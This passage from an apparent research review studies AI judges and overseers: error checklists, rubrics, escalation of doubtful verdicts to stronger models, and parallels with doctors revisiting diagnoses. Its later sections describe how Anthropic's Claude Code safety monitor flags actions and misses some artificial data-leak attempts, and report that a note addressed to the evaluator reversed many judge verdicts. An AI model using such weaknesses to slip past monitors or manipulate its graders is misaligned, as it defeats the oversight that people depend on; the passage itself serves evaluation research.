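| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 68.7% |

Gemini's false alarm rate was 1.04% with or without the list, so the list also seems to have helped it tell flawed chains from sound ones. But this rate is based on 2 false alarms in 193 sound chains, and the true rate could be close to 4%. The researchers didn't report false alarm rates for the other three models. All 193 chains were mathematics solutions, which rarely stray from their goal. A list that includes "goal deviation" might cause more false alarms when the monitor reads an agent's exploratory notes.

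Three of the nine types of error account for 23 of Gemini's 24 points of improvement. With the list, it located 94% of loops, up from 2%, 98% of goal deviations, up from 30%, and 92% of premature conclusions, up from 44%.

Gemini may have detected the loops even without the list but not counted them as errors. Its instruction then was to judge whether the reasoning was logically correct, and repeating "wait, but hold on" does not make a false statement. The list made clear that a loop counts as an error. The same explanation could apply to Park's omissions, because a judge might not count a skipped step as "a factual or logical error".

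Listing a type of error helps less when the judge already knows it is an error but has trouble spotting it. The list included "missing constraints", yet Gemini located only 42% of these errors with the list and 40% without it. To find one, the judge has to reread the question and notice a condition that the solution never mentions. A checklist written for that question could include the condition, which a general list of error types can't do.

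A list can also cause a weaker model to miss some kinds of error. GPT-4o located more misreadings with the list than without it (74% vs. 60%) but fewer contradictions between steps (72% vs. 92%).

### Can a model write its own checklist?

It would be impractical for people to write a checklist for each of millions of outputs. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the checklists instead. The checklists were made up of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. Eight models then judged responses, either using these checklists or reasoning freely before the verdict.

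When the judges chose the better of two responses, free reasoning without a checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models. The researchers also tried using checklists only for pairs on which ten verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type, where chance alone would produce two or three. When the judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48.

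No single method of writing the checklists was best for every judge. GPT-4o, which wrote the checklists, was also one of the judges, and using them selectively often improved its pairwise choices. Its own checklists gave it no outside knowledge, so the benefit must have come from working out the criteria before judging or from applying them one at a time.

More structure is not always better. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that putting the whole rubric in one prompt was the most accurate way to grade open-ended answers, reducing the normalised grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. Going through a list item by item had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many specific criteria.

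### What if the list omits the actual error?

In a Berlin study, a diagnostic checklist that left out the patient's disease made medical students more confident but no more accurate. The AI experiments mostly resemble the other half of that study, in which the checklist included the disease. Park's team created exactly the three types of error on their list, and Wang's team labelled every flawed chain with one of the nine types on their list.

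Park and colleagues point out that listing errors in advance is circular, because developers can list only the errors they already suspect, and the ones they most need to catch may be those they haven't thought of. Results from the omission prompt suggest that emphasising one type of error can make a judge worse at finding others, but they don't show what happens when a type is left off the list.

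Researchers could test this by removing one entry at a time from Wang's list. Without "reasoning loop", Gemini might go back to locating 2% of loops, or it might still find them using the entry on goal deviation. Researchers could then add an entry for "any other error" and measure whether it restores the catch rate and how many false alarms it adds.

A rubric can also lead a judge to overrate work that fits it only superficially. Ma and colleagues examined cases in which their best grader disagreed with the experts. When its grades were too high, the grader had often rewarded proofs that followed the rubric's structure or used sophisticated methods, even though their central claims were false.

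### Specific content against general reminders

Medical experiments gave mixed support to the prediction that specific content helps more than general reminders. The evidence from AI judges is stronger, and Ma's results allow a rough comparison of a marking scheme with self-criticism. When the judges criticised their own assessment of a proof and scored it again, o3's average error fell from 1.11 points to 1.06 and o4-mini's rose from 1.40 to 1.42. In the experiment without reflection, the marking scheme cut o3's error by 0.61 points and o4-mini's by 0.68. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the scheme, because the judges that reflected started with smaller errors and so had less to correct.

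Ma and colleagues also varied how strictly three judges were told to follow the marking scheme, which changed their instructions but gave them no new information. The strict version lowered all three judges' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This made o4-mini and Gemini more accurate, because they had been too generous, but made o3 less accurate, because it had not been. All three also became worse at ranking the proofs. The strict instruction only shifted the judges' thresholds, whereas the marking scheme had also helped them tell better proofs from worse ones.

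The prediction holds best where an answer can be right or wrong and someone has correctly written down what to check. It fails for the physics essays, where marking guidance did not improve the models' rankings. A false reference solution was much worse than none.

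## Can an overseer tell which cases need a second look?

A second look can correct errors, but it can also introduce new ones. An overseer might keep most of the corrections and avoid most of the new errors by reviewing only the verdicts it doubts most. This works only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 items and gets 900 right. When it reviews its verdicts, it corrects 40% of the wrong ones and changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones.

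| Verdicts reviewed | Errors among them | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 900 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| The 200 least certain, if confidence is informative | 60 | 24 | 14 | 910 |
| The 200 least certain, if confidence carries no information | 20 | 8 | 18 | 890 |

Reviewing all 1,000 verdicts lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. Reviewing only the 200 least certain raises it to 91% if they include 60 of the 100 errors. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, those 200 amount to a random sample and accuracy falls to 89%, which is better than 85% only because the overseer reviewed fewer verdicts.

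The formula for repaired and spoiled answers implies that review raises accuracy only if more than s/(r + s) of the reviewed verdicts are wrong, where r is the repair rate and s the spoil rate. In the example this is 20%, or 40 errors among the 200 verdicts. The calculation assumes that r and s are the same for doubtful verdicts as for confident ones, which is probably too optimistic, because doubtful verdicts may be harder to correct and easier to spoil. If the rates for the 200 were 25% and 15%, review would repair 15 verdicts and spoil 21, so accuracy would fall slightly even if confidence helps predict which verdicts are wrong.

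### Do doctors know which diagnoses to revise?

In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues asked 47 resident doctors in Hamilton, Ontario, to diagnose 16 written cases quickly. They then asked the doctors to reconsider every diagnosis and decide whether to keep or change it.

The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%). Sixteen of the changes turned a wrong or partly right diagnosis into a fully right one, and three did the reverse. The other 41 made no difference to whether the diagnosis was fully right. Fully right diagnoses rose from 309 (41.5%) to 322 (43.2%).

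These figures give a repair rate of 3.7% and a spoil rate of 1.0%. At those rates, a second look would raise accuracy if fewer than about 79% of first diagnoses were right. Letting the residents choose therefore made review fairly safe, but it left almost all the errors uncorrected.

The residents had some sense of which diagnoses were wrong. They changed about 13% of the diagnoses that weren't fully right and 2% of those that were, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. Their threshold for changing an answer was very high, perhaps because a doctor can doubt a diagnosis without having a better one. They also spent an average of only 17 seconds on each second look. Monteiro and colleagues favour the knowledge account, in which residents who knew the disease didn't need to reflect and those who didn't know it couldn't benefit from reflecting.

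Doctors' stated confidence has been even less useful in some experiments. Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, had 24 physicians diagnose simulated patients with hormone disorders. The physicians misdiagnosed 47% of 111 cases, and their median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both right and wrong diagnoses (p = 0.24). The researchers excluded endocrinologists and picked the five hardest of ten cases, so many of the physicians may have lacked the knowledge to notice their mistakes.

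Physicians' confidence also tracks difficulty only weakly. In an online experiment, 118 American internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of easier cases and 5.8% of harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so overconfident physicians could skip a test that would expose an error.

Costa Filho and colleagues found the same pattern among the 61 medical students who diagnosed skin lesions. The students' accuracy fell from 69% on the six easier images to 20% on the six harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 68% to 56%. Structured reflection didn't significantly improve calibration. Students who reflected were overconfident by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for students who did a crossword instead (p = 0.19). The students who reflected were more accurate in their final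 diagnoses (50% compared with 38%), though they had already been about 5 points ahead in their first diagnoses.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still help identify cases that need a second look. If confidence is 12 points lower on hard images, hard images will still be overrepresented among the least confident answers. How well this works depends on *resolution*, the difference between a person's confidence when right and when wrong. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung found little evidence of well-calibrated confidence across 77 studies, but only 11 of them measured resolution.

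### Quick verdicts with a stronger judge behind them

The medical evidence suggested that confidence would be a poor guide to which items need a second look. Confidence has been a considerably better guide for some AI judges, particularly *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 even at low reasoning effort.

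In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev choose the better of two responses and passed the pair to GPT-6 whenever Jev's confidence was below a threshold. They fixed the threshold in advance and tested the combination on 1,610 new pairs, 31% of which went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

The combination worked because Jev's confident verdicts needed little correction. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time, and GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the same items. The savings shrink when the first judge often has low confidence. On two other sets of pairs, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

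Selection mainly saves money here, because GPT-6 is more accurate than Jev overall and sending it everything would also raise accuracy. In the example of 1,000 items, by contrast, the same overseer did the review, which did more harm than good unless it concentrated on likely errors.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran a similar test with Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking on, as the stronger judge. Opus alone was right on 91.7% of pairs from LLMBar, which tests whether responses follow instructions, and 94.4% from JudgeBench, which tests whether they are correct. The last column below is a rough calculation of the accuracy if the same share of pairs had gone to Opus at random:

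| First judge and test | First judge alone | Share sent to Opus | Combined accuracy | With random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, LLMBar | 87.4% | 10% | 90.7% | about 88% |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider, LLMBar | 87.1% | 17% | 91.7% | about 88% |
| Jev, JudgeBench | 82.3% | 60% | 92.3% | about 90% |
| pplx-decider, JudgeBench | 81.1% | 41% | 91.5% | about 87% |

With pplx-decider as the first judge and Opus as the second, the combination matched Opus alone on LLMBar at 21% of the cost. Kev-4B, a small decision model, did much worse as the first judge and had to send 80% of the pairs to Opus to get within a point of Opus's accuracy.

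The difference comes partly from how well each model's confidence distinguishes its wrong verdicts from its right ones. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B was less confident in a wrong verdict than in a right one in only 63–66% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For Jev and pplx-decider, the figure ranged from 71% to about 90% across five tests. In the example of 1,000 items, reviewing the 200 least certain verdicts would break even if this figure were about 68%, assuming confidence follows normal distributions.

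Even good confidence scores need a suitable threshold. Subramanian set one for Kev-4B using 78 items from another test, RewardBench 2, that happened to be easier than the test's other items, so the system sent only 16% of those other items to Opus and was 17 points less accurate than Opus alone. Li and colleagues recommend a more cautious rule, which uses the lower end of the estimated accuracy range instead of the best estimate. With about 100 labelled examples from the task at hand, this rule cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

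### Reasoning only where it is likely to help

A developer can also use one model and turn on its reasoning only for some items. Zhang and colleagues, who compared Qwen3 judges with reasoning on and off, trained a small program called a *router* to make this choice. The router uses a numerical summary of the question and the two responses, not the judge's confidence, to predict whether reasoning will be worth the extra computation. Its training data came from 40,000 response pairs that the judge had assessed in both modes.

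On pairs like those in its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, while using about half the compute. Turning reasoning on for the same share of pairs, chosen at random, gave lower accuracy, so the choice of pairs mattered. The router also beat random selection on unfamiliar test sets.

Much simpler routers were nearly as accurate as Zhang and colleagues' router. With the 4-billion-parameter judge and a limit of four times the cost of direct verdicts, theirs reached 85.8% accuracy at 3.4 times the cost. A simpler router that looked up similar training examples reached 84.1% at 2.5 times the cost.

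Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code reasons only about actions that its quick first pass would block. This works well when dangerous actions are rare. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, then at the error rates Anthropic measured, the first pass would flag about 93 of them along with 8,500 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong. The second pass would clear roughly 8,100 of the harmless actions, but also about 10 of the dangerous ones. The monitor would reason about fewer than 9% of all actions.

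If the first pass allows a dangerous action, that action never gets a second look, which is why the first pass has such a low threshold for flagging actions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the first pass missed 1.8% and the full system missed 5.7%. More reasoning may not catch many of the real dangerous actions that the full system misses, because in most of those Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to.

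In this system, a person takes over only after the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent stops. After earlier blocks, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task and try again. Users tend to stop looking closely when they have to approve every action, so asking them less often may help them look more closely at the cases that matter. Anthropic also reports that the monitor's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so the monitor showed no sign of the fatigue that affects people.

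### Disagreement between samples

A judge that doesn't return probabilities can still show doubt by giving different answers when asked repeatedly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares this with two other signals for deciding which prompts to refer for a better judgment. The test covered 500 prompts and allowed referral of a quarter of them. The results are shares of the gain that a perfect selection would have achieved:

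- The gap between the judge's scores captured 5%.
- The width of the range that the judge gave when asked for a 95% confidence interval captured 26%.
- The spread of five independent scores did about as well as the confidence interval.

A small gap between two responses' scores can mean that the judge is unsure or that the responses are about equally good, in which case a better judgment gains little. Even the better signals missed about three-quarters of the possible gain.

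In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), the first judge is a reward model, which scores responses without giving reasons. Sending the pairs of responses with high estimated uncertainty to a language model raised accuracy more than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

A developer can also use agreement to decide when to leave an answer alone. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a system that samples several answers to a question and uses a judge to choose among them. If all the answers agree, the system skips the judge, which it could do for 352 of 500 school mathematics problems. In a separate check on 30 questions, the system kept the majority answer on 22 and changed the other eight only where it had supporting evidence. It corrected two wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. With so few questions, this is weak evidence that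 the spoil rate is close to zero.

Skipping the judge also means nobody checks an answer that is wrong in every sample. Reasoning adds to this concern, since Althoubi found that models' wrong answers matched one another more often with reasoning on.

### Errors that raise no doubt

Escalation can't correct an error if the first judge is confident and the second would make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that this is common. It compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as ratings of essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

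This left little for a second judge to correct. Even when the researchers chose the thresholds knowing the right answers, passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

Jev and the three language models may have made some of these shared errors because they applied a stricter standard than the human raters, not because they overlooked the same faults. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, all four gave lower scores on average than the raters did. GPT-6 could correct more of Jev's verdicts in Li and colleagues' experiments, where many questions had objectively right answers.

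Misleading presentation also makes low confidence a less reliable sign of error. When Li and colleagues used pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately, Jev was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6. Jev's confidence was lower for a wrong verdict than for a right one in 76% of comparisons, down from 84% when the two answers had the same style.

Deliberate manipulation could be worse. Subramanian took the worse of two responses and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of those from another decision model, Mercury-Decide, but none from a third, DReX-Max. If the first judge is confident in a reversed verdict, the case will never reach the stronger judge.
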